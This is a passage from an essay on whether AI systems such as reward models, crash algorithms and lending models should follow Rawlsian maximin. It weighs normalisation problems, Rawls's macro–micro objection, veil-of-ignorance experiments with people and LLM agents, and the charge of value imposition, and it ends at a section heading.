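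This reverses a usual advantage of maximin. According to *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which draws on Amartya Sen's work, maximin needs to know only who is worse off, not by how much, while a utilitarian needs to compare the sizes of gains and losses. But the choices don't reveal the level of each group's welfare, which maximin relies on. A utilitarian can ignore added constants, since 2 extra points for group B raise the average for both answers by the same amount.

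Estimates of how well off a group is are also less certain for small groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF does much worse when some groups supply far less data than others, and proposes estimating the groups' rewards partly from traits they share.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

A developer can force the rewards onto a common scale. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) describes a simple method that scores each person's worst available option 0 and their best 1. In all three rows of the table, the detailed answer then scores 1 for A and 0 for B, and the brief answer scores 0 for A and 1 for B. Maximin rates the answers as equally good, and if the model may mix them, it writes each half the time.

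The arbitrary constants no longer affect the result, but the set of available options does. Suppose the model could also write a rambling answer, which has a reward of −6 for A and 0 for B on the original scale. Group A's scores become 1 for the detailed answer and 0.8 for the brief one, because both are so much better than rambling. Group B's scores are 0.33 and 1. If the model has to choose one kind of answer, maximin now picks the brief one, whose lowest score is 0.8 rather than 0.33. Adding an answer that neither group wants has changed the choice between the other two. This violates a principle listed in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which a preference between two options should depend only on those two.

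Normalising also gives everyone the same range, whether they have a slight preference about style or urgently need an answer they can understand. Alamdari and colleagues favour a related method that measures the fraction of all possible policies a person would rank below the chosen one. Their experiments support it as a fair way of combining preferences, and it requires no common unit of welfare. But someone who ranks the chosen policy above 60% of the alternatives may be content or in serious difficulty, so this method protects the person who ranks the chosen policy lowest, who may not be the worst off.

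Other scales also have hidden effects. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) combines people's views on who should receive a donor heart. It scales the weights each person gives to the criteria so that their squares add up to 1, then averages them across people. Someone who cares about a single criterion contributes a total weight of 1, while someone with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two criteria contributes 1.4. Making the weights themselves add up to 1, rather than their squares, would remove that difference. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) warns that normalising rewards during training can likewise shift influence towards people whose preferences give a clearer signal.

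A developer might instead tie the zero point to something every group has seen. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses using the answer "I don't know" as a reference. This would fix the constant, provided everyone finds that answer equally unsatisfying, which is doubtful if some users can easily look things up elsewhere and others can't.

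*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) uses no reward scores and minimises the largest loss from predicting any group's choices. These losses share a unit, but they measure how predictable a group's choices are. The lowest possible average log-loss is about 0.33 for a group that makes the same choice 90% of the time and 0.69 for one that is evenly divided. The rule could therefore prioritise people who hardly mind which answer they get. The method's trade-off version, which gives some weight to the average loss, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

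These scales are useful even though none of them is neutral. A developer could try several, then ask people in each group how well the resulting models serve them. If the same group comes out worst under every reasonable scale, the case for helping it is strong, but if the worst-off group depends on the scale, maximin doesn't settle which group to help.

### When to measure

Critics of Rawlsian fairness in language technology have found two loopholes that depend on time. One is testing on early adopters. A company builds a speech recogniser for young people in big cities, who adopt new products quickly and give fast feedback, and promises that everyone else will benefit later. The promise sounds like an appeal to the difference principle. But people speak differently and have different needs, so improvements for one group may not help another group, and the company may never serve the others.

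Suppose this plan gives older speakers, the worst-served group, an error of 0.40 today and a forecast error of 0.20 in three years. A plan that includes them from the start has a highest group error of 0.30 today and a forecast of 0.25 in three years. Minimax favors the second plan on today's figures and the first on the forecast. A company that breaks its promise can't use Rawls's principle to justify its plan, because the principle requires the benefit to reach the worst-off. But a designer still has to choose a date for the comparison and decide how much three years of bad service should count.

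The other loophole is measuring error at a single moment, on a representative sample of current users. Suppose the error is 0.20 for young speakers. Among older speakers, it is 0.20 for half and 0.60 for the other half, so their average is 0.40. If the older speakers with the higher error stop using the product, the average for the remaining older speakers is 0.20. The highest group error has halved, although the software has not improved for anyone.

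The critics conclude that developers should aim for roughly equal performance across groups instead of the best minimum. Their strongest reason is that a gap can drive people away, as it did in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, so a minimum that is tolerable today may not last. That is a good argument for looking further ahead, which maximin can do if the designer measures outcomes over several years. Aiming for equality would not close the second loophole. Once the worst-served older speakers have left, both groups have an error of 0.20, and the company could report equal performance. Under either rule, the developer needs data from people who have stopped using the product or never started.

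## Whether Rawls's principle applies to single machine decisions

Rawls had answers to most of these questions about measurement, but he designed them for the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions. They give little guidance for a car with half a second to brake or a model scoring one loan application, so one of the main objections to maximin machines comes from Rawls's own theory.

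### A macro principle

Harsanyi had attacked maximin with small cases, such as a doctor who has to decide which of two patients gets a scarce drug. Rawls replied in 1974 that he had not intended the criterion for doctors treating patients or universities treating students, because it is a "macro not a micro principle". In a postscript to his article, Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He asked whether different moral principles apply once a situation involves more than some number x of people. He also pointed out that his cases are easy to enlarge. For example, a country has to decide whether scarce medical staff should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to those with the least hope, a choice that affects hundreds of thousands of people.

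The basic structure has a special function: it sets the terms on which people make all their other agreements. If it differed from single decisions only in numbers, Harsanyi would be right. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that unregulated market dealings could make some people so poor that they had to accept whatever the rich offered. Each deal might look fair by itself, and no single employer or bank can see the total effect, but taxes and property law can correct it. People can then pursue their own aims within the rules.

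Rawls also lifted the veil of ignorance in stages. People first choose principles in the original position, then write a constitution, then pass laws, and finally apply those laws to particular cases. They learn more at each stage, and at the last one they know all the facts. A car choosing between two pedestrians is at that last stage. A programmer who makes the car choose from behind a veil of ignorance is therefore applying the veil at the only stage where Rawls removed it completely.

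A rule inside one machine also lacks the principles that Rawls ranked above the difference principle. A bank might reduce its error for the worst-served group by reading applicants' private messages, and minimax alone would favour doing so. Rawls's ranking forbids this if it violates a basic liberty, however much the group gains.

Helping the worst-off people in one system may not help the worst-off people in society. Suppose a lender is choosing between two models. Model P has a lower error rate for the group it serves worst, but model Q makes fewer mistakes overall, and the extra lending creates jobs and tax revenue. If the poorest workers can expect 18,000 a year under P and 19,000 under Q, the difference principle favours Q, even though minimax on group error picks P.

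Harsanyi's point about scale still has some force when applied to software. A manufacturer may install the same crash algorithm in millions of cars, which makes it more like a public policy than like one doctor's decision. But applying Rawls's principle would then mean comparing policies by people's prospects over a lifetime, not by their chances in each crash.

### Four difficulties with a veil for algorithms

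A designer might set aside the difference principle and borrow only the original position, asking which algorithm people would choose if they did not know how it would treat them. This approach has at least four difficulties.

Maximin is a cautious rule, and few choices about algorithms meet Rawls's three conditions for using it. An international treaty on AI comes fairly close, since nobody knows the odds and the worst outcomes could be terrible, although people may also have a lot to gain above the guaranteed minimum. Most design choices are smaller, and engineers can reverse them. Someone who has visited ten museums of impressionist painting gets little from a cautious recommender that suggests an eleventh. A maximin system for betting on horses would never place a bet. A sensor that turns on the lights makes so many low-stakes decisions that it makes sense to aim for the best average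 result. People who buy insurance are cautious by definition, so caution suits a system that checks their claims, but the reason comes from the nature of insurance, not from Rawls's veil of ignorance.

It is also unclear who should be behind the veil. Researchers who study predictions of reoffending usually compare the people whom a model classifies, but possible victims of crime and the taxpayers who fund prisons also have a stake in those predictions. Rawls didn't face this problem, because he included everyone in the society. Including more people can change who is worst off, since the victim of someone wrongly classified as low-risk may lose more than someone wrongly kept in jail.

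Even with a settled list of people, "the least advantaged" can be a misleading category. Suppose the members of a mutual insurer each pay 100 for cover against a loss of 10,000, and a model checks their claims. A member whose valid claim is rejected loses 10,100, which is 100 more than the same loss would cost without insurance. If the model ever makes this mistake, applying maximin to final outcomes means abolishing the scheme, though every member had good reason to join. Rawls avoids such results by comparing broad social positions and leaving out extreme cases. A designer who follows him can keep the scheme but can no longer use maximin to protect members whose valid claims are rejected, though a fair claims system should protect them.

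Rawls's veil also hides probabilities, which many questions about a classifier depend on. One model might wrongly reject 100 valid claims for every false one it accepts, while another accepts 100 false claims for every valid one it rejects. People behind his veil could not tell the two apart. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a thinner veil, under which people are uncertain of their own future role but may know general probabilities. Designers could use it to compare error rates, but knowing the probabilities removes one of Rawls's reasons for maximin and makes Harsanyi's averaging easier to defend.

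A designer could answer that the original position is adjustable. Rawls tested it against firm convictions, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, and was prepared to revise either the original position or the convictions until they agreed. But people have fewer firm convictions about the right balance of errors in a claims model, so there is less to test it against. The veil can still help a design team notice whose interests it has ignored, though the team can't assume that reasoning behind the veil will lead to maximin.

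### A social contract written by a machine

A more ambitious proposal applies Rawls's theory to a whole society, as he intended, but has a machine do the reasoning. An AI system with a nation's data would compare possible lives without favouring anyone, then derive a social contract for the government to follow. The appeal of using an algorithm is that it has no wealth or social class to forget, whereas people cannot really forget who they are. In the proposal's opening example, the president of a fictional island state, Aipotue, has such a system write new laws. According to the proposal, current AI is adequate for the job.

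One of the suggested methods comes from the study of traffic and uses an example with two routes through life. Everyone on the wide route loses 10 years of healthy life. On the narrow route, the loss grows with crowding, from almost nothing when few people take it to 10 years when everyone does. If people choose for themselves, they all take the narrow route and lose 10 years each. An even split lowers the average loss to 7.5 years, because half the people lose 10 and the other half lose 5. Under the proposal, this improvement is the benefit of the veil of ignorance.

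However, that is the utilitarian answer. Somebody loses 10 years under both arrangements, so maximin rates them as equally good. Under leximin, 99 of 100 people would take the narrow route and lose 9.9 years each, and one would take the wide route and lose 10, for an average loss of about 9.9 years. A government that used the traffic method would get something close to Harsanyi's contract, labelled as Rawls's.

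Critics' more basic objection is that handing over the deliberation defeats its purpose. For Rawls, fair terms of cooperation come from an agreement among the people who will live by them. Those people need a sense of justice, the ability to understand the principles and act from them instead of merely complying. They also have a duty to support just institutions and help improve them. An AI system is not one of the free and equal citizens whom the contract binds, so its output cannot replace their agreement. Letting citizens adjust the algorithm does not solve the problem, because they would need a fair procedure for choosing the adjustments and could use that procedure to settle the contract themselves.

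This is a good argument against giving a machine authority, but it does not make the machine's reasoning useless. The original position is hypothetical, and Rawls worked out largely on paper what its occupants would choose. That was legitimate because readers could check his argument and reject it. A language model could contribute arguments on the same terms. Neuman (2026) similarly holds in *Justice After Identity* that models may help people compare principles and notice whose perspective is missing, but that a model's recommendation cannot make a distribution legitimate.

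The critics' case also depends on whether engineers build the principles into a system, as Leben does with leximin, or legislators put them into the law around it. Either can be done without the other, so a leximin car could operate in a country whose laws ignore Rawls. But a system that reasons from behind a veil about how to govern people needs both, because those people must already have agreed on the institutions that control it. The European Union's AI Act, though not a Rawlsian law, is an example of external regulation. It sets transparency duties and provides for a public database of high-risk systems, and a company can meet those requirements without training anything by maximin.

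### What language models choose behind a veil

Recent experiments give another reason not to replace the choosers with a model. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer with groups of AI agents instead of students. The agents ranked four rules for distributing income without knowing which income class they would be in, then took turns speaking until they agreed unanimously or ran out of rounds. The table shows how many groups agreed on each rule.

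| Rule | Students | AI agents, main run | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum income | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Highest average income | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Highest average above a guaranteed floor | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Highest average with a limit on inequality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

In the main run, 29 of 33 groups chose a high average with a floor, and none chose maximin. But 14 of the 33 groups that used Chinese models chose maximin, compared with 4 of 33 that used American ones. When the agents' role descriptions were in English, 30 of 34 groups chose the average with a floor, but when they were in Spanish, only 17 did and 15 failed to agree. So if a government asked a model to choose behind a veil of ignorance, the government's choice of model and language would partly determine the answer.

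Deck and colleagues warn against treating AI agents as equivalent to human subjects. The students earned real money according to the rule they chose, while the agents' payoffs were symbolic, so the agents lacked the stake that makes Rawls's choosers careful. The agents may also have learned about the original experiment from their training data, in which case their agreement could partly be recall.

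Neuman describes tests that would separate some of these explanations. Researchers would give a model the same choice under four conditions: with no assigned identity, with an identity such as "employer", behind a veil, and with an equal chance of being each person. A model that reasons as Rawls did should treat the last two differently, because equal chances give it a reason to average the outcomes. Using invented groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, would make it harder for a model to repeat familiar political views about real ones. Passing every test would show only that a model can follow Rawls's reasoning, which is not evidence that the reasoning is right.

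### AI inside the basic structure

Gabriel accepts that Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure and argues that some AI systems now belong to it. Courts use algorithms to help decide on bail and parole. Agencies use them to decide who gets welfare or public housing, and banks and insurers use them to decide who gets loans or insurance. In Gabriel's view, these institutions are combinations of people and technology, so their software is part of the institution rather than a neutral tool added to it.

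He gives two reasons for applying principles of justice to such systems. The systems affect background justice, because they turn a person's past choices into future opportunities and so influence how inequality builds up, and they profoundly affect people's lives. Their operators must therefore be able to justify them publicly, and the systems must respect basic liberties and support fair opportunity. Under the difference principle, a system should also make the worst-off at least as well off as any other possible design would. A system that leaves the most disadvantaged people worse off than before fails this standard, however efficient it is.

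This is a strong reply to the macro–micro objection for a welfare agency, and it supports something close to maximin for choosing between designs. But the agency would have to compare income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect, and a low group error is a poor substitute for these. Gabriel cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's observation that a credit score can help to cause the default it predicts, because the lender charges a risky borrower more. If the borrower then defaults, the prediction is recorded as correct, so minimising the highest group error would do nothing about that harm.

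Applying the principle to each part of the basic structure, rather than to the whole, also needs more justification. The mortgage applicants whom a lending model serves worst may be richer than most people who never apply, so putting them first could do little for the least advantaged in society. A government might also use taxes to offset an inequality that the model creates. Gabriel replies that later payments cannot repair damage to self-respect, and that designers can prevent some inequalities only at the start. That is a good reason to examine the design as well as the tax system, but it doesn't require each machine to maximise the minimum outcome among its own users.

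Gabriel is less certain about systems outside the main economic and political institutions. Search engines and recommenders influence what people believe and want, but it is unclear whether they affect background justice in the relevant way. He holds that such systems must at least be compatible with just institutions, and that their developers may still owe the public a justification. A car's decision in a crash can determine who lives, but such crashes are too rare to have much effect on the distribution of wealth and opportunity. Gabriel's argument therefore supports the public's claim to a say in the rules for driverless cars, but it does not require the car to use maximin.

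### Duties for technology companies

Philosophers disagree about whether private companies can belong to the basic structure. Some include only institutions with legal power to coerce people. Abraham Singer, for example, would leave companies out to protect freedom of association, and have the state regulate them. Others include any institution that affects people's lives deeply enough. Westerstrand takes this second view in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems* (2025). She argues that providers of influential digital systems have gained power over people's opportunities and that regulation alone cannot deal with the consequences, so these companies should share the duties of the basic structure.

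Westerstrand's earlier paper, *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024), shows what those duties might involve. It turns Rawls's principles into guidelines for anyone who develops or deploys AI, and keeps his order of priority. First, a system must not threaten anyone's basic liberties. Second, it must not damage people's opportunities, so a company that cannot deal with bias or explain the results should not use AI to recruit staff. The difference principle applies only after these two requirements are met. Developers therefore could not justify mass surveillance by its benefits to the least advantaged, whereas a maximin rule on its own might allow them to.

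In her example, a bank's lending model respects liberties and has had its biases reduced, but it mainly benefits shareholders. It fails the difference principle because it does nothing for the least advantaged. The principle does allow shareholders to gain more than the poorest people. If one model would bring shareholders 100 and the poorest 5, and another 20 and 3, the principle favours the first, even though it widens the gap.

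Westerstrand concedes that it is difficult, if not impossible, to estimate precisely how a system affects the least advantaged. This is a serious problem for maximin, which requires identifying the option with the best minimum. A company that cannot estimate the minimum can still study the likely effects on different groups, publish what it finds and drop a design that clearly hurts the poorest. Her guidelines are therefore more convincing as a basis for oversight than as an objective for training. They may also reach too far, because they cover every organisation that deploys AI. A café that uses a chatbot to take bookings has too little power over people's lives to justify treating it like a court or a large bank.

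### Borrowing the procedure

Leben uses the veil only as a tool for solving problems of cooperation, so he does not need to place his car in the basic structure. If the tool works, Rawls's intentions for it don't matter. Writers in other fields have also used maximin without relying on Rawls's intentions. Gibson's *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* describes a version that gives absolute priority to the happiness of the worst-off person as "loosely Rawlsian in inspiration", with an unclear relation to what Rawls believed. In Gibson's example, leximin ranks benefits of 6, 6 and 2 above benefits of 55, 5 and 2, so one person forgoes 49 units for another to gain one.

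Leben's answer, unlike Gabriel's and Westerstrand's, would support a maximin rule inside a single machine if its premises were true. Leben avoids the charge of misreading Rawls, but he also gives up Rawls's reasons. He cannot appeal to the liberties that the two principles protect, or to the guaranteed minimum that makes further gains less important, because a crash algorithm provides neither. He has to rely on the argument from cooperation, which helps little in a crash.

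Leben also ends up agreeing with Harsanyi that the same principle should apply at every scale. If one principle should govern two farmers, a nation and a car, it should also govern a doctor with one dose of a drug. Rawls could set Harsanyi's medical cases aside by limiting his principle to institutions. Leben wants robots to use leximin in rescue and medicine, so he has to accept its results in those cases or explain what is wrong with the cases.

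## What people choose from behind a veil of ignorance

Leben's and Harsanyi's arguments both depend on what people would choose if they did not know who they would be. Philosophers have mostly answered this question by reasoning, but researchers have also asked thousands of people. Participants can't forget their sex, class or religion, so the researchers withhold a smaller fact, usually which position each participant will have in a game or a crash.

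### Help from an AI assistant

The experiment closest to a machine that follows maximin comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Weidinger, McKee, Gabriel and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five studies. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees from separate fields, some much denser than others, and earned a bonus for each tree harvested from their own field. The participant chose a rule for an AI assistant that would harvest extra trees. It could help the players who started out most disadvantaged, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had the densest fields.

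One group of participants chose before learning which field was theirs, while a control group already knew. The other three players were computer programs, though in four of the five studies the instructions described them as people. The table shows how much higher the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were behind the veil. If half of the control group made that choice, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% made it behind the veil.

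| Study | People analysed | Task | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 776 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 707 | Real-time video game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 196 | Rules labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

The last study suggests that wording matters. Participants still saw charts of what each rule would do, but they were no longer told that one of the rules helped "the most disadvantaged".

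After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field at random and asked which rule they would choose for another, hypothetical round. The important cases were people who had gained from their chosen rule but would now lose by it. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept to that rule, compared with 30% in the control group. This difference probably overstates the veil's effect, because the control group had known that the rule would benefit them, and many may have chosen it for that reason. A more convincing comparison is within the veil group, where only 29% of those who had chosen the largest harvest kept to that rule when they would lose by it.

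Rawls's argument for maximin is about caution, but these participants mostly talked about fairness. In the first study, mentioning fairness or equality when explaining a choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. However, people gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just helped the disadvantaged will naturally call the choice fair. The fourth study's result is also hard to explain by fairness, since participants still favoured the worst-off position when they knew there was nobody else to be fair to.

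These results support giving the worst-off some priority, but they don't show how much. Suppose the players would harvest 5, 10, 20 and 30 trees, and the assistant can add either 6 to the lowest harvest or 10 to the highest. Maximin favours helping the player with 5, but so do a rule that counts that player's trees twice as heavily as the others' and a rule that nobody should end up with fewer than 10. A choice between these two options therefore can't show which rule people are following. To test for strict maximin, researchers would have to offer a choice in which the worst-off player gains one tree and everyone else loses a hundred.

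### Choices between lives

Experiments on life-and-death decisions seem to show the opposite. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019), participants imagined having an equal chance of being anyone affected by a decision and said what they would want for themselves. They then judged the ordinary version of the case. A control group either skipped the first step or did a different exercise.

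One case concerned a driverless car that could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Participants imagined an equal chance of being any of the ten people, which meant a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian. They therefore had a 0.9 chance of living if the car swerved and 0.1 if it didn't. In one experiment with 735 people, the control group considered the same case with the odds reversed, so that both groups had to think about probabilities and other people's positions. Participants who had imagined equal chances were still more likely than the control group to approve of a car that minimises deaths.

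The pattern held in two other cases described in *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019). In one, taking a hospital patient off oxygen would save nine earthquake victims. In the other, people chose between charities, and their choice could decide whether a real $200 went to cure two people of blindness in India or one in the United States. In both cases, people who had first imagined that they could be any of the people affected chose to help the larger number more often.

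The same researchers called their early results "contrary to the Rawlsian account" in a 2017 conference abstract, *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment*. They later argued in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences.

The experiments do not justify the first of these claims. Somebody dies whatever the car does, so the worst outcome is the same either way and maximin gives a tie. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of the nine pedestrians, and the utilitarian rule favours them too. The same is true in the oxygen and charity cases. A follower of Leben's book and a follower of Harsanyi would give identical answers in all three cases, so the results can't support one over the other. They do show that people who think impartially become more willing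 to save the larger number.

The instructions also built in Harsanyi's version of the veil, because they stated equal odds and asked for a self-interested answer. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, objected that this turns a moral question into a question about risk. Someone told they will probably be a pedestrian has a selfish reason to save pedestrians. Two of the critics and another colleague therefore ran a version in which participants were equally likely to be the passenger or a pedestrian. If each manoeuvre kills everyone on one side, a selfish chooser then has a 50% chance of living either way. Support for saving the larger number still rose, so self-interest probably isn't the whole explanation.

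People also favour saving the larger number when they are not behind a veil. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing care for newborn babies, included a choice between sending a lifeboat to five people and sending it to one. An overwhelming majority sent it to the five, although some egalitarian philosophers think the fair answer is to toss a coin.

### A crash with a maximin option

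An Italian experiment separated the two rules by using chances of survival instead of certain deaths. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) asked 239 people about a hypothetical crash involving a passenger and three pedestrians. Participants saw these chances of survival for three manoeuvres, but not the names of the rules. The last column is calculated from those chances.

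| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger first | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 2.00 |
| Utilitarian | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 1.02 |
| Maximin | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 1.92 |

Maximin raises the lowest chance of survival from 1% to 38%, but results in 0.9 more expected deaths than the utilitarian manoeuvre. Everyone made the choice three times. First they saw only the four chances for each manoeuvre, without roles. Then they learned which chances belonged to the passenger and which to the pedestrians, but not who they would be themselves. Finally, half of them learned that they were the passenger and half that they were a pedestrian.

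| Manoeuvre | Roles hidden | Only own role hidden | Told they are the passenger | Told they are a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger first | 4% | 6% | 28% | 5% |
| Utilitarian | 64% | 52% | 28% | 72% |
| Maximin | 33% | 42% | 44% | 23% |

Bruno and colleagues had expected the first, thicker veil to produce more support for maximin, as Rawls's theory suggests, but it produced less. However, their thick veil hid less than Leben's, which conceals how many people share each chance. Their participants could see that the utilitarian manoeuvre gave three people out of four a 99% chance. Everyone also answered the questions in the same order, so support for maximin might have risen from the first veil to the second because participants had already answered once. A follow-up study suggested that the order in which people received the information affected their choices.

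Few participants seem to have calculated which option gave them the best chance of survival. In the second question, only 6% chose to put the passenger first. If "even odds" of being the passenger or a pedestrian meant a 50% chance of being the passenger, that option gave the chooser a 66% chance of survival, compared with about 50% for either of the other manoeuvres.

Once participants learned their own role, overall support for maximin fell from 42% to 33%. Passengers and pedestrians also chose differently, because the utilitarian manoeuvre saves the pedestrian and almost certainly kills the passenger. For passengers, maximin was a compromise between sacrificing themselves and sacrificing two other people, and more of them chose it than either alternative.

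This is the most direct evidence on whether people would agree to a maximin car, and it doesn't support Leben. Behind both veils, more than half the participants picked the utilitarian manoeuvre. But the evidence doesn't show that people would agree to a utilitarian car either, since between a third and two-fifths of participants were willing to accept almost one more expected death to spread the risk.

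### Income with a guaranteed floor

Participants in all these experiments had to choose from a short list that left out an obvious compromise. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's income experiment, which Deck and colleagues repeated with AI agents, offered students the highest average income with a guaranteed floor, and most of the student groups chose it. Only one group chose maximin, and only one chose the pure utilitarian rule, the highest average with no floor.

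The floor rule can select the same plan as either leximin or utilitarianism, depending on where the floor is. Among the three plans for Ana, Ben and Chloe, a floor of 4 rules out X, which leaves Ana with 1. The rule then selects Y over Z because Y has the higher total, whereas leximin selects Z. A floor of 1 allows X, and the rule then selects the same plan as utilitarianism.

Rawls had partly anticipated this result, since he did not rely on maximin to defend the difference principle against rival principles that include a guaranteed minimum. The students' choice is therefore evidence against the difference principle as a rule for sharing income, but not against Rawls's view that people would be cautious when the worst position is unbearable.

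It also helps explain why Weidinger and colleagues found so much support for helping the worst-off. A participant who wanted a floor and then the largest harvest could not choose both, and helping the most disadvantaged player was the closest option. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing mixed rules of this kind.

Their task was also unusually favourable to the worst-off because the assistant only added trees, so nobody ended up with less than they started with, and no lives were at stake. In a crash, protecting one person means endangering others, and the number of people harmed is hard to ignore. Training a predictive model falls between these two cases. Reducing the worst group's error takes nobody's property, but in the intensive care experiment it led to many more mistakes about other patients.

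### What people approve and what they would buy

Car buyers are not behind a veil of ignorance, because they know they will usually be the passenger. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reported six online studies in which people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that protect passengers at all costs. Bruno and colleagues' participants, by contrast, found utilitarian cars more appealing to buy than passenger-first or maximin cars. However, they answered after considering the crash from several positions, which few people do when buying a car.

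*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that, in an earlier study, most people favoured sacrificing the passenger even when they imagined being the passenger, though fewer did so than when they imagined being the pedestrian.

Crash preferences also differ between countries. In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, each participant judged 13 dilemmas in which, as Paulo et al. explain, a car kills one of two people or groups. Respondents in many East Asian countries had a weaker preference for saving the young. These dilemmas could not test maximin, because whoever the car hits is certain to die. But Weidinger and colleagues see considerable stability across cultures in preferences for sharing out income and wealth, and cite veil experiments in India, Korea, Poland and the United States as evidence.

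A veil of ignorance may reduce selfishness without producing agreement. The economist Michael Kurschilgen ran a laboratory experiment in which some participants had to state their moral views behind a veil before acting on them. According to UniDistance, a Swiss university, they behaved less selfishly than the others, but their judgements of fairness moved further apart because people who began with different ideals followed them more closely. Telling participants what their peers had chosen did not reduce the division. If this is typical, the veil can remove disagreements that come from self-interest, but not those between followers of Rawls and Harsanyi.

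The agreement of a few thousand volunteers may not make a rule legitimate for everyone else, but designers can still learn from their choices. The experiments give reasonable support to an assistant that puts the worst-off first when it shares out extra help. The students' preference for a floor fits designs that limit the worst result and then improve the average, such as Diana and colleagues' relaxed algorithm, which caps every group's error. In Danaher's example, Leben's car would add about 2.8 expected deaths to raise the lowest chance of survival by four percentage points. None of the experiments supports that choice, and most of the Italian participants refused to accept 0.9 more expected deaths even for a rise of 37 points.

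## Whether building in one theory of justice imposes it

The volunteers in these experiments spoke only for themselves. Even if nine people in ten had chosen maximin, the tenth would still have to cross the road in front of cars that follow it. Critics who call this value imposition need not think that maximin is a bad rule. Their objection concerns what people owe to those who disagree with them, and it has four premises:

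1. Free people who reason well disagree about justice and will go on disagreeing.
2. A rule inside a machine binds people who never agreed to it.
3. Nobody may bind others by a contested rule without a justification that those others could reasonably accept.
4. Maximin is contested, and the people who reject it could not reasonably accept the case for it.

If all four are true, a company or government that puts maximin into such a machine forces a theory of justice on people and has no right to do so.

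### Rawls's part in the objection

Rawls supplied the premises about disagreement and justification. His premise about disagreement is the reasonable pluralism of *Political Liberalism*. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) concluded that citizens use political power properly only if they sincerely believe their reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that other free and equal citizens might accept them. It isn't enough that others can understand the reasons. The theologian Michael Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him, but nobody could have expected him to accept Calvin's reasons.

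Rawls also thought citizens would differ over which conception of justice is most reasonable, and this softens his demand. If officials and citizens argue in the right way and then vote, the resulting law binds even the minority who think another law would be better. The minority only have to be able to see the view behind the law as reasonable, "even if barely so".

*Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* defends a stricter test. Rawls had argued that we cannot expect citizens to endorse a constitution based on a whole outlook on life, such as a religion, that conflicts with their own. But most people have a collection of separate beliefs rather than a complete outlook, and overriding one of those beliefs is just as disrespectful to the person who holds it. On this view, the test is whether reasonable people dispute a belief, however narrow it is. For example, the belief that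 people who work hard deserve more is very widely shared in the United States, and Rawls is among the few who deny it. Anyone who holds it can reasonably object to a rule based only on who has least.

The stricter test would rule out every crash rule, not just maximin, because reasonable people also dispute the utilitarian rule. Yet the car has to do something. Rawls's milder test is more useful, and under it the fact that many people reject maximin does not rule out that they could accept a justification for it.

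A designer who wants a rule that all reasonable conceptions of justice could support still has a better case for a guaranteed minimum, like the one Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students chose, than for maximin. Rawls described a family of such conceptions, of which his own is "but one". Each lists certain basic rights, liberties and opportunities, gives them special priority, and ensures that all citizens have adequate means to use their freedoms. Guaranteeing adequate means is a weaker requirement than making the smallest share as large as possible.

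People with different theories of justice can also agree on giving modest extra weight to badly served groups, forming a small overlapping consensus. A follower of Rawls may want the extra weight for the sake of the worst-off, while a utilitarian may want it as insurance against a wrong estimate of how many users belong to each group. They are unlikely to agree on absolute priority for the worst-off, because a utilitarian has no reason to accept it once the estimates are good.

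The premise that machines bind people holds for some machines more than others. Rawls meant his test for judges, officials and candidates for office who are dealing with fundamental political questions, and he exempted the media and the associations of civil society. Courts plainly use bail algorithms to exercise the kind of power he had in mind. A chatbot with several competitors is closer to a newspaper, because dissatisfied users can leave. A driverless car falls in between. A company writes its crash rule, but the state allows it on the road, and pedestrians cannot choose which cars they meet.

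### If maximin is simply the right answer

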